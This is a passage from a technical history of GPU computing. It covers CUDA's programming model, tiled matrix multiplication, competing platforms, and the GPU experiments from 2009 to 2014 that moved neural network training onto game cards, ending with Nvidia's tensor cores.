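The last line starts 3,907 blocks of 256 threads each. Each thread computes its own number, `i`, from its block and its position in the block, and calculates one result. A million isn't a multiple of 256, so the last block has 192 extra threads, and the `if` keeps them from writing past the end of the data.

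Blocks distinguish CUDA from Brook. All the threads in a block, up to 512, run on the same multiprocessor and can use its shared memory. They can also wait for one another at a barrier, a point in the program that no thread passes until all have reached it. Threads in different blocks can't do this. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck, Garland and Skadron, 2008) explains that the chip must be free to run the blocks in any order, all at once or one after another.

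This restriction is inconvenient. When a program adds up a million numbers, each block can add its own share, but combining the totals generally takes a second kernel. In return, the same program works on a cheap chip with one multiprocessor and an expensive one with 16. When Nvidia went from 128 to 240 processors in 2008, it reported at the Hot Chips conference that customers' programs ran up to twice as fast without changes. This was possible because a CUDA program, like a pixel shader, never specifies how many processors it needs.

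### Matrix multiplication in tiles

The shared memory solved the problem Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan had found in 2004, that computing neighbouring pixels meant fetching the same numbers repeatedly. The simplest CUDA program for multiplying two matrices, W and X, still has that problem. Without using the shared memory, it gives each entry of the result its own thread, which fetches a row of W and a column of X from the card's memory.

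Each multiply-add needs two new 4-byte numbers and counts as two operations, so the program needs 4 bytes of data per operation. The top GeForce 8800 of 2006 could do 346.5 billion operations a second, which would have required 1,386 gigabytes of data a second, as Kirk and Hwu (2009) calculate in their course slides. Its memory delivered 86.4 gigabytes a second, which limits the program to at most 21.6 billion operations a second, about 6 per cent of the chip's peak.

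The remedy is to let a block of 256 threads calculate a square of 16×16 entries together:

1. Each thread fetches one number from W and one from X and puts them in shared memory. The block now has a 16×16 tile of each matrix on the chip.
2. The threads wait at a barrier until both tiles are complete.
3. Each thread multiplies a row of the first tile by a column of the second, 16 multiply-adds in all, and adds the products to its running sum.
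4. The threads wait again, so that nobody overwrites a number that another thread still needs. Then they fetch the next two tiles.

In CUDA, with `row` and `col` for the thread's place in the result and `ty` and `tx` for its place in the tile:

```
__shared__ float Wt[16][16], Xt[16][16];
float sum = 0;

for (int t = 0; t < n / 16; ++t) {
    Wt[ty][tx] = W[row * n + t * 16 + tx];
    Xt[ty][tx] = X[(t * 16 + ty) * n + col];
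    __syncthreads();

    for (int k = 0; k < 16; ++k)
        sum += Wt[ty][k] * Xt[k][tx];
    __syncthreads();
}
result[row * n + col] = sum;
```

Sixteen threads use every number that one of them fetched. For two matrices of 1,024×1,024, the loads from the card's memory fall like this:

| | Without tiles | With 16×16 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers each thread fetches | 2,048 | 128 |
| Numbers all threads fetch | 2,147 million | 134 million |
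| Multiply-adds per number fetched | 0.5 | 8 |
| Fastest speed the memory allows | 21.6 billion operations a second | 346 billion operations a second |

The sixteenfold reduction raises the memory limit almost exactly to the chip's peak. Tiles of 32×32 would halve the loads again, but this method would then need 1,024 threads per block, and the maximum was 512.

The actual speed rose by less, from 10.6 billion operations a second for the simple program to 46.5 billion for the tiled one, on matrices of 4,096×4,096. With memory no longer the limit, the processors spent much of their time on instructions that do no arithmetic on the matrices, such as working out addresses and reading from shared memory. Nvidia's own matrix library reached 128 billion on this generation of chips, and its second version, which used blocks of 64 threads instead of 512, reached 204 billion. Few researchers could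 have written such code, but with a library they didn't have to. Buck says that Nvidia started a library team at the same time as CUDA.

Programs directly control both CUDA's shared memory and Imagine's on-chip store, so the two are often compared, but only Imagine's store could pass results from one kernel to the next. Data in CUDA's shared memory lasts only as long as its block, so a kernel has to write its results to the card's memory before the next kernel can use them. CUDA programmers therefore had to merge several steps into one kernel to get the first kind of saving, which raised the grid example from 6 operations per number to 25.

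### The cost of CUDA in every game card

Nvidia put CUDA into the whole GeForce 8 series, including cheap cards and laptop chips, rather than reserving it for Tesla, its expensive line of scientific products. Nearly all the buyers of CUDA-capable GPUs wanted them for graphics. By February 2008 Nvidia was shipping a million of these GPUs a week and had shipped more than 50 million, according to *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008), its slides for a talk at Stanford.

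Some of the cost was in silicon. A bit of fast on-chip memory usually takes six transistors, so the shared memory of a GeForce 8800 took about:

```
16 multiprocessors × 16,384 bytes × 8 bits × 6 = 12.6 million transistors
12.6 million / 681 million on the chip         = 1.8 per cent
```

Even this memory wasn't only for CUDA, because it also held data for shaders when the chip was drawing. The circuits for barriers and free access to memory took up more space, but the engineers who wrote the compiler and libraries probably cost more. Nvidia didn't report what it spent on CUDA. Its total research and development spending, which also covered everything else it was designing, rose from $553 million in the year to January 2007 to $856 million in the year to January 2009.

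CUDA brought Nvidia's investors little at first. Nvidia went from a profit of $798 million in the year to January 2008 to a loss of $30 million in the next, and its shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value between October 2007 and November 2008. Investors had more immediate reasons to sell than doubts about CUDA, though people now often blame the fall on those doubts. The financial crisis was driving down shares everywhere, AMD had brought out strong and cheap rivals to Nvidia's cards, and Nvidia had set aside $196 million to deal with faulty laptop chips. CUDA made a bad year somewhat worse, but the share price doesn't show by how much.

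### Teaching CUDA

The parallel chips in game cards are useful for computing only if people know how to program them. In 2007 David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu, a professor at the University of Illinois, taught a semester-long course on CUDA there. Their students came from computer science and other fields, and some worked on research problems such as reconstructing MRI images. The University of Virginia spent three weeks of an undergraduate course on CUDA, and after three lectures its students could write a correct program for grouping data into clusters.

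Other teachers used material from Kirk and Hwu's course. Many of the slides on tiled multiplication that Kim (2011) used in a class at Georgia Tech came from it. The course also grew into their textbook, *Programming Massively Parallel Processors* (2010). According to an endorsement in the book, students of parallel programming need truly parallel hardware to see any benefit, and GPUs were in millions of desktop and laptop computers.

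Nickolls and colleagues counted tens of thousands of CUDA developers within a year of its release. They also reported that the MRI program ran 263 times as fast as on a CPU, and a simulation of stars 50 to 250 times as fast. The CPU programs ran step by step, so these comparisons overstate the GPU's advantage, as Oh and Jung's figures probably did in 2004. Still, a scientist with such a CPU program could get results in minutes instead of hours by using a card that cost a few hundred dollars. Oil companies, defence contractors and university scientists were among the first users.

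### AMD, OpenCL and Larrabee

ATI was the first to announce that it wanted its chips to do more than graphics. GfxSpeak's *2007* dates ATI's Stream Computing Initiative to 29 September 2006, a few weeks before the GeForce 8800. ATI presented a financial risk simulation that ran 16 times as fast as before and an oil and gas program that ran 20 times as fast, but had no finished product for programmers. AMD bought ATI the following month. AMD's first tool, Close to Metal, gave programmers almost direct access to the chip's own instructions, which suited very few of them. In late 2007 AMD followed it with Brook+, a version of Stanford's Brook.

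AMD thus stayed closer to Stanford's Brook language than Nvidia did, which seems to have been a disadvantage. Brook programmers had to recast a problem as streams, while CUDA programmers could keep the arrays and pointers of ordinary C and let threads in a block work together. AMD soon dropped Brook+ for OpenCL, a standard that Apple proposed and an industry group published in December 2008. OpenCL has the same structure as CUDA, with threads called work-items and blocks called work-groups, each group having its own local memory. OpenCL programs could run on chips from AMD, Nvidia, Intel and others, although a program tuned for one chip was often slow on another. By the time OpenCL products appeared, CUDA was about two years ahead in libraries, courses and users, and this lead later became a barrier to competitors.

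Intel tried to build a graphics processor out of CPU cores. Its Larrabee chip, described in 2008, had many small cores that ran the same instructions as an ordinary PC processor. Each core had normal caches and a unit that worked on 16 numbers at once. Software did nearly all of the rendering, including the conversion of triangles to pixels, and only texture lookups had dedicated circuits, so a programmer could in principle have replaced the whole graphics pipeline. But Larrabee had to compete with game cards that did the fixed steps in cheaper and faster circuits, and Intel cancelled it as a consumer graphics product in December 2009. Intel later used part of the design in its Xeon Phi processors for supercomputers.

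Larrabee's greater flexibility might have made it well suited to neural networks, but it lacked the millions of sales to gamers that would have put it on researchers' desks.

### Did public research lead directly to GPU computing?

In 2026 Dally and Pat Hanrahan argued in *Communications of the ACM* that more than 30 years of public research led directly to GPU computing. Both took part in that history, so they know it well but aren't neutral, and Dally is still Nvidia's chief scientist. They also begin their account after Utah and say little about the games market.

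They are largely right about the programming language. The Department of Energy and DARPA helped pay for Merrimac, Stanford developed Brook for machines of that kind, and Buck brought the idea of kernels on a GPU from Brook to CUDA. AMD's system came from the same research. Hanrahan and Sugerman, who had both worked on Brook, helped write Intel's paper on Larrabee. Nearly every serious attempt at GPU computing in these years involved somebody from the Stanford group.

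The evidence that stream processing influenced the hardware is weaker. Lindholm and colleagues explain the unified processor by the needs of graphics, and none of their 15 references is a paper on stream processors. Engineers can leave out an influence, and the name "streaming multiprocessor" suggests a debt to Stanford. But ATI had independently unified its shaders for a console, and the features that made CUDA easier to use than Brook are largely ones that stream processing ruled out. Nickolls and colleagues write that stream programs don't let the threads of a kernel depend on one another, while CUDA has shared memory and barriers for that purpose. These features resemble those of older parallel computers at least as much as those of Imagine. Dally had also given a different account in 2021, with Stephen Keckler and Kirk. The abstract of their *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit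 (GPU)* describes graphics chips that became useful to scientists and then acquired features for them, and it doesn't mention public funding.

Leaving out Utah understates the public contribution. ARPA's grants there had helped pay for hidden-surface and shading methods that graphics chips still used, and DARPA later supported the Geometry Engine and Pixel-Planes. But an account that ignores games would give public funding too much credit. Merrimac had a design, a programming language, simulated results and government support, yet its designers didn't get the roughly $6 million they needed to develop the processor. Nvidia could spend about a hundred times that amount on research and development in a single year because people bought its chips to play games.

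## The experiments that moved neural network training to GPUs, 2009–2014

In 2005 a game card trained a small neural network only about 1.5 times as fast as a CPU running well-tuned code. By 2009 the cards were much faster, and CUDA had replaced shaders as the way to program them. Researchers also had a new kind of network that needed the speed, the deep belief network, which Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had introduced in 2006. It learns its layers one at a time from unlabeled examples, so it can be trained on almost any pictures or recordings that researchers collect.

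To train one layer on a batch of pictures, a program repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies the pixels by the weights and uses the results as probabilities to switch each neuron in the layer on or off.
2. It runs the same weights in the opposite direction to reconstruct the pictures from the neurons.
3. It calculates the neurons again, this time from the reconstructions.
4. It compares how often each pixel and neuron were active together in the real pictures and in the reconstructions, and adjusts the weight between them to shrink the difference.

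The first three steps take one matrix product each and the fourth takes two. After training, the layer's neurons become the input for the next layer.

### A hundred million weights at Stanford

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train neural networks with 100 million weights. The published examples they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. DARPA helped fund the work.

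They used a GeForce GTX 280 with 240 processors and compared it with a dual-core CPU running Goto BLAS, one of the fastest matrix libraries of the time. These are the times for a million examples. The last two columns are estimates based on the five matrix products in each update:

| Weights | CPU time | GPU time | Speedup | CPU, billion operations a second | GPU, billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
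| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |

The largest model took about 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. Ten million examples would have taken about five hours on the GPU and two weeks on the CPU.

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to bigger matrices, which give the GPU more blocks of threads to switch between while it waits for memory. The estimates suggest this was a small part of the reason. Between the second model and the third, the GPU's speed rose by less than a fifth, while the CPU's fell by almost three quarters. A tuned matrix library shouldn't slow down that much when the matrices grow, so something else in the CPU program was probably slowing it down.

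The paper's most useful advice was to keep the weights on the card, as Steinkraus, Buck and Simard had done in 2005, because the connection to the computer's main memory is slow. As an example, Raina and colleagues say that multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the card spent only 0.5 per cent computing and the rest moving data. The percentage must be too low. The product takes two billion operations, and even at the card's theoretical peak of 933 billion a second that is 2.1 milliseconds, or about a tenth of the total. But a card that spends up to nine tenths of its time waiting for data is still a poor investment, so they organised training like this:

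1. Copy all the weights to the card's memory once, at the start.
2. Copy training examples to the card occasionally, as many at a time as will fit.
3. Calculate the updates from small batches, 192 examples in these tests, and keep all intermediate results on the card.
4. Copy the weights back when training is over.

The drawback is that the network has to fit in the card's memory. The GTX 280 had one gigabyte, enough for 250 million 4-byte weights if it stored nothing else.

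The speedup also depended on the shape of the network. When each neuron was connected to only a small patch of the picture, the program multiplied many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and the GPU was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU. Even so, the GPU cut the training time of a four-layer network of this kind, with 96 million weights, from several weeks to about a day.

### Speech in Toronto and pictures in Bonn

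Hinton's group used GPUs for speech. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences. The network received 11 overlapping slices of sound, an eighth of a second in all, and estimated which of 183 labels fitted the middle slice. The best version had nearly 14 million weights and an error rate of 23.0 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

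Mohamed and colleagues used a ready-made software library and one of the four GPUs in a rack-mounted Tesla S1070. Training their largest network took about 5 minutes per pass through the recordings without labels, then 13 minutes per pass with them. They give no CPU times from which to calculate a speedup. They had enough computing power to compare networks of one to eight layers and many different widths, and found that adding a second layer helped a great deal, while adding layers beyond the fourth hardly helped.

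In a follow-up, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reduced the error rate to 20.5 per cent. By November 2012 the approach had spread to industry. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of research groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

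In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009), Scherer and Behnke of the University of Bonn worked on convolutional networks for pictures of up to 512 by 512 pixels. A picture that size takes up a megabyte in 32-bit numbers, but each multiprocessor on their GTX 285 had only 16 kilobytes of fast shared memory, so their program kept a strip of 70 by 8 pixels there. A set of 8 by 8 weights, moving two pixels at a time, has 32 positions along this strip. The program then replaced two rows of the strip and repeated the process.

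The program used each pixel it loaded in 128 multiplications, because 16 positions of the weights cover the pixel and the program calculated eight outputs at once. This arithmetic intensity was high enough that the arithmetic units, rather than the memory, limited the program's speed. One of the largest networks took 34.1 milliseconds per picture on the GPU and 3,751.8 on a Core i7 CPU, and in all their tests the GPU was 95 to 115 times as fast. At those speeds, a single pass through 24,300 pictures, the size of a common training set, takes 14 minutes on the GPU and 25 hours on the CPU. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a more general program by other programmers, which was only 2 to 24 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU.

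### Old algorithms with more computing in Lugano

Researchers had been using increasingly complicated methods to beat the record on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, doubted that recognising the digits required deep belief networks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), they went back to a plain network, without convolution or layer-by-layer learning, and trained it in the ordinary way with a forward and a backward pass. The network was much bigger than usual, with up to 12 million weights. They stretched and rotated the digits afresh for each pass through the training set, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

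The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a GTX 280 and got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35 per cent. The previous records were 0.39 and 0.40 per cent. The forward and backward passes ran 40 times as fast as on the group's CPU, a Core 2 Quad. At that rate, the same training would have taken about six months on the CPU.

The program updated up to 5 billion weights a second, about 20 times as many as the GeForce 6800 Ultra in 2005 and twice as many as the eight simulated CNAPS chips. Game cards had overtaken this specialised hardware about 15 years after it appeared. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) gave the rate as 7.5 billion.

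Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their result supports this for MNIST, since the training method was decades old. But the result also depended on deforming the digits, a technique that Simard, Steinkraus and Platt had used in 2003.

The group then turned to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used two GTX 480 and two GTX 580 cards. These cards had a general-purpose cache, and the program ran two to three times as fast on them as on a GTX 285, unchanged. The group could therefore leave much of the data handling to the cache instead of managing shared memory by hand, as Scherer and Behnke had. Their program also let researchers choose the number of layers and the size of each, whereas earlier GPU programs worked only for networks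 of a particular form.

The program ran about 10 times as fast as CPU code optimised only by the compiler for small networks, and more than 60 times as fast for the largest. One pass through the training pictures took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. The networks set records on the standard tests MNIST, NORB (photographs of toys) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

Fast training also made results more reliable. Cireşan and colleagues trained their best NORB network 100 times, each time from different random weights. The error rate averaged 2.53 per cent but ranged from 1.72 to 3.69, so a single run could have been misleading. Each run took five passes of 2,080 seconds, so all 100 need about 12 days on one card, compared with nearly two years at a sixtieth of the speed.

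In 2011 the group won a contest to recognise traffic signs. Its entry averaged the answers of several networks and had an error rate of 0.56 per cent, half that of the human test subjects. In his history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the winners, calls this the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. He has an interest in the question, but the contest did take place a year before the Toronto group's better-known victory.

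### Intel's objection

By 2010 many researchers, in neural networks and other fields, were reporting that GPUs made their programs 10 to 1,000 times as fast. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) argued in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* that most of these comparisons were unfair. The 12 researchers, all from Intel, ran carefully tuned programs for 14 common calculations on an Intel Core i7-960 CPU and a GTX 280, the GPU that Raina's and Cireşan's groups had used. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average, though the CPU was faster on two of the calculations. The GPU was more than 10 times as fast on only one, a test for collisions between objects, because that program could use the card's texture circuits to look up answers.

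To use a CPU's full arithmetic power, a program needs to use all the cores and instructions that handle several numbers at once. The Core i7 had four cores, and each could work on four numbers at a time, so a program that runs on one core and handles one number at a time uses only a sixteenth of that power. Compared with such a program, a GPU that is seven times as fast as the best possible CPU program would appear 112 times as fast.

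Several of the neural network experiments have a close relative among Intel's 14 calculations:

| Experiment | Reported speedup | CPU program | Similar calculation in Intel's test | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, largest model | 73 | Two cores, tuned library | Matrix multiplication | 3.9 |
| Scherer and Behnke | 95–115 | One core, optimised by compiler | Convolution | 2.8 |
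| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 40 | Not described in detail | Multiplying a list by a constant and adding another | 5.3 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | 10–60 | Optimised by compiler | Convolution | 2.8 |

Cireşan's group, in the third row, changed the weights after every picture, as Steinkraus's had in 2005. Memory speed limits how fast such a program runs, and the GTX 280's memory was 4.4 times as fast as the Core i7's.

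Raina's experiment overstated the GPU's advantage, although its use of a good library makes it look like the safest comparison. Its CPU ran the largest model at about 3.6 billion operations a second, while the Core i7 multiplied matrices at 94 billion. Even allowing for Raina's older CPU, which had half as many cores, the GPU's advantage falls from 73 times to five or six.

Lee and colleagues seem to be right about the chips they tested, and their method even favoured the GPU somewhat, since they left out the time it takes to copy data to the card. But the blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, pointed out that the card they tested, the GTX 280, was two years old and that Intel had no fast GPU of its own to sell. Newer cards widened the gap. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, measured 1,221 billion operations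 a second for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580, 13 times the Core i7-960's speed. Intel's 2011 chips could do about twice as much arithmetic per core, which reduces the GPU's lead to a factor of about six.

Researchers cared about how fast their own programs ran, and by that standard the speedups were real. But a student who spent a month learning CUDA might have got much of the same benefit by tuning a CPU program instead. Cireşan and colleagues considered this in 2010. They thought that CPU instructions that work on four numbers at once could give at most a fourfold gain, which wasn't enough, and that splitting the work between cores would be hard.

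### AlexNet on two game cards

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered from the internet and paid online workers to label. From 2010, its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if the right one wasn't among them. The winning programs, which didn't use neural networks, had error rates of 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011.

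Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes their network, now known as AlexNet. The network has 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

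Krizhevsky trained it on two GTX 580 game cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, because the network was too big for one. Each card held half the neurons of every layer. The cards could read each other's memory directly, but this was slower than reading their own, so they exchanged results only at certain points:

1. **Layer 1.** Both cards receive the whole photograph. Each applies 48 sets of weights to it.
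2. **Layer 2.** Each card uses only its own results from layer 1.
3. **Layer 3.** Each card uses the results of both cards.
4. **Layers 4 and 5.** Each card again uses only its own results.
5. **Layers 6 to 8.** These are the fully connected layers, and each card uses the results of both.

The restriction also halved the arithmetic in layers 2, 4 and 5, from 822 million to 411 million multiply-adds per photograph, because each neuron in those layers had half as many inputs. As a side effect, in every run the first-layer weights on one card came to respond mostly to edges and patterns regardless of colour, while those on the other card responded mostly to colour.

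The split let Krizhevsky train a larger network. Its error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many sets of weights in the convolutional layers, and it took slightly less time to train.

Training took five to six days. The amount of arithmetic follows from the sizes of the layers:

```
one photograph, forward pass:    0.72 billion multiply-adds
× 2 operations × 3 for forward
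  and backward passes:           4.3 billion operations
× 1.2 million photographs
× 90 passes:                     4.7 × 10^17 operations
```

Training took five and a half days, so the two cards together averaged about a trillion operations a second, or 500 billion each. That is roughly 40 per cent of the speed Coates and colleagues later measured for plain matrix multiplication on an overclocked card of the same type, a very good result for a program written by one student. A Core i7-960 running at the 94 billion operations a second it reached in Intel's test would have needed 58 days to do the same work.

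The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up had 26.2. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. A single network without the extra training had an error rate of 18.2 per cent on the photographs set aside for checking, a rate that would still have won easily.

### A thousand machines or three

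Google had trained a much larger network earlier that year, without GPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tested whether a network could learn what a face is from unlabelled pictures. They gave it one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights, and training took three days on 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines.

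Google's DistBelief software ran five copies of the network at once on different parts of the data, with each copy spread over 169 machines. Each copy sent its weight changes to a central group of servers and fetched the latest weights from them, without waiting for the other copies. This made the system tolerant of slow or broken machines, but the copies often worked with slightly outdated weights.

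One neuron in the finished network distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, although the training pictures had no labels showing which contained faces. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 per cent. Other neurons responded to cats and to human bodies. After further training with labels, the network sorted ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories with 15.8 per cent accuracy, up from about 9 per cent for the best earlier method.

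The Google experiment had used 1,000 machines for three days, which few universities could arrange. Andrew Ng repeated it at Stanford with Adam Coates and others, using ordinary servers with four GTX 680 game cards each. Ng had worked on both the Google experiment and the 2009 Stanford one. The Stanford group trained a network with 1.8 billion weights in an experimental setup close to Google's. They report that three servers could train networks of more than a billion weights in a couple of days.

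Connecting the servers was harder than getting fast arithmetic. A GPU with 250 million weights needed only milliseconds to work out the changes for one picture, but sending those changes to another server over standard Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds:

```
250 million weights × 4 bytes        = 1 gigabyte = 8 gigabits
ordinary Ethernet, 1 gigabit/s       = 8 seconds
InfiniBand, 56 gigabits/s at best    = 0.14 seconds
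```

The group therefore bought InfiniBand, a kind of network used in supercomputers, and sent as little over it as possible. They cut the picture into tiles and gave each GPU the neurons for one tile, rather than a copy of the whole neural network. With four GPUs, each takes a quarter of the 200 by 200 pixel picture and fetches only the pixels just beyond its edges from its neighbours.

Twelve GPUs did work comparable to that of 16,000 CPU cores, or more than 1,300 cores per GPU, but the speed of the chips can't explain this ratio. Running Intel's tuned matrix multiplication, 16,000 Core i7-960 cores could do about 376 trillion operations a second. Twelve GTX 680s could do less than 10 trillion, at the roughly 800 billion each that Coates and colleagues measured for their main calculations. By this estimate, Google had about 40 times as much arithmetic power. Even if its cores were much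 slower than Intel's, most of that power must have been lost while machines waited for one another or repeated work with outdated weights. The Stanford experiment therefore mainly shows the advantage of fitting a calculation into a few closely connected machines, which the GPUs made possible.

With all 16 servers, the group also trained a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. It turned out worse than the smaller one:

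| Best neuron's accuracy | Always "no" | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Coates and colleagues were surprised by this and suspected that networks of that size needed new algorithms.

### The GPU, the data and the training methods

These experiments help to settle how much of AlexNet's success was due to the GPU. ImageNet clearly mattered, because a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small training set, and AlexNet tended to memorise even ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. But every entrant in the contest had those photographs, and the best of the others still had an error rate of 26 per cent.

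The training methods mattered too. Between layers, AlexNet replaces negative numbers with zero, while most earlier networks used a smooth S-shaped function. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this change made learning six times as fast, about the same speedup as a GPU of the time gave over the best CPU code. To prevent memorisation, they used a new method called dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers for each training example. They also cropped the photographs in slightly different ways, mirrored them and varied their colours. The CPU prepared these variations while the GPUs processed the previous batch, so they added almost no time.

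Dropout improved the network but roughly doubled the number of training steps, which made fast hardware more necessary. A Core i7 would have needed 58 days for a single run of the final network, even with perfectly tuned code. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to train many versions to find out which layers, functions and settings worked, and the averaged entry alone took seven networks. With CPUs, they would have needed a small cluster and the software to run it. Google had both and could have trained a network like AlexNet without GPUs, but GPUs allowed three people at a university to do it with two cards made for games.

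Computing power alone would not have been enough, as Stanford's 11-billion-weight network showed a year later. In their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues credited both hardware and data, and expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### cuDNN and the spread of GPUs

In 2012 a group that wanted to train convolutional networks on a GPU usually had to write its own CUDA code or adapt somebody else's. Krizhevsky published his, but such code was hard to write well. Coates and colleagues' first version of the main calculation ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards that could do more than a trillion. To speed it up, they had to change the network slightly so that many neurons took input from the same patch of the image and the program could compute their outputs as one matrix product. They suggested that somebody could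 turn such solutions into a library.

Bryan Catanzaro, the group's co-author from Nvidia, worked on cuDNN, a free library that Nvidia released in September 2014. It contains tuned routines for the standard steps of a neural network, mainly convolution. Sharan Chetlur, Catanzaro and colleagues explain its method in *cuDNN* (2014). Like Microsoft's program of 2006, the library unrolls convolution into a matrix product. With 3 by 3 weights that move one pixel at a time, the unrolled matrix would take about nine times as much memory as the input, so cuDNN never stores all of it. It assembles one small tile at a time in the chip's shared memory and multiplies it.

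Most researchers used cuDNN through frameworks such as Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a user lists the layers of a network and the framework handles the training. Caffe already ran on GPUs, but with cuDNN it trained a standard network 36 per cent faster and needed less memory. Framework developers no longer had to rewrite their code for each new generation of cards, because Nvidia updated cuDNN instead. The library worked only on Nvidia's chips, so anyone who switched to another manufacturer had to do without it.

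By then most ImageNet entrants had moved to GPUs. A chart from Nvidia's presentations shows 4 entries using them in 2012, 60 in 2013 and 110 in 2014. These must be submissions, not teams, since only 36 teams took part in 2014 and many submitted several versions. Nvidia had an interest in a high count, but the increase is too large to doubt the trend. The winning error rate fell to about 11 per cent in 2013 and to 6.7 per cent in 2014.

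The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, was one of the exceptions, because Google trained it with DistBelief using only CPUs. The team estimated that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. A group from the University of Oxford came second with an error rate of 7.3 per cent, using networks that each took two to three weeks to train on a single computer with four Nvidia cards.

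## GPUs redesigned for neural networks, 2015–2026

The cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had no circuits designed for neural networks. Nvidia began to add some as researchers switched to its GPUs. Its P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, did 16-bit arithmetic at twice its 32-bit speed. In 2017, the V100, part of the Volta generation, introduced a new kind of unit that only multiplies matrices and adds the results. Nvidia named it the tensor core, after the mathematical term for tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

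### One step of a tensor core

A tensor core takes three 4×4 matrices, A, B and C, and computes A × B + C. Each of the 16 entries in the result is the sum of four products and one entry of C:

```
row of A:       0.5    2    1    3
column of B:    4      1    0    2
products:       2    + 2  + 0  + 6   = 10
entry of C:                             7
result:                                17
```

The core does the 64 multiply-adds for all 16 entries in every clock cycle. Nvidia puts 640 of these cores on the V100, eight in each multiprocessor, and gives their combined peak as 125 trillion operations a second:

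```
640 cores × 64 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1.53 billion cycles = 125 trillion
```

Adding C makes such a small unit useful for large matrices. A product of two 4,096×4,096 matrices splits into 4×4 blocks, and each block of the result is the sum of 1,024 block products. The core computes this sum by using each step's output as the C of the next step. The vertex circuits of early graphics hardware could not do this. The whole product takes 1.1 milliseconds at the V100's peak speed, though real programs reached only about two thirds of that speed. Nvidia's best library for the GeForce 8800 generation would have needed about 0.7 seconds.

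A tensor core also moves less data. An ordinary GPU processor reads three numbers from its registers for each multiply-add, so 64 multiply-adds require reading 192 numbers. The tensor core does the same work by reading the 48 numbers in A, B and C once. Nvidia says this hardware is eight times as fast per multiprocessor as the P100's 32-bit arithmetic, and twelve times as fast per chip. The P100 could already double its speed by using 16-bit numbers, so the matrix unit itself accounts for about a factor of four per multiprocessor.

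Programmers rarely program a single tensor core. The 32 threads of a warp work together on 16×16 matrices, and most researchers left even that to Nvidia's libraries. The first versions of these libraries used the tensor cores only if the matrix dimensions were suitable multiples of four or eight, so increasing a layer's outputs from 1,000 to 1,001 could move its computation to the slower processors.

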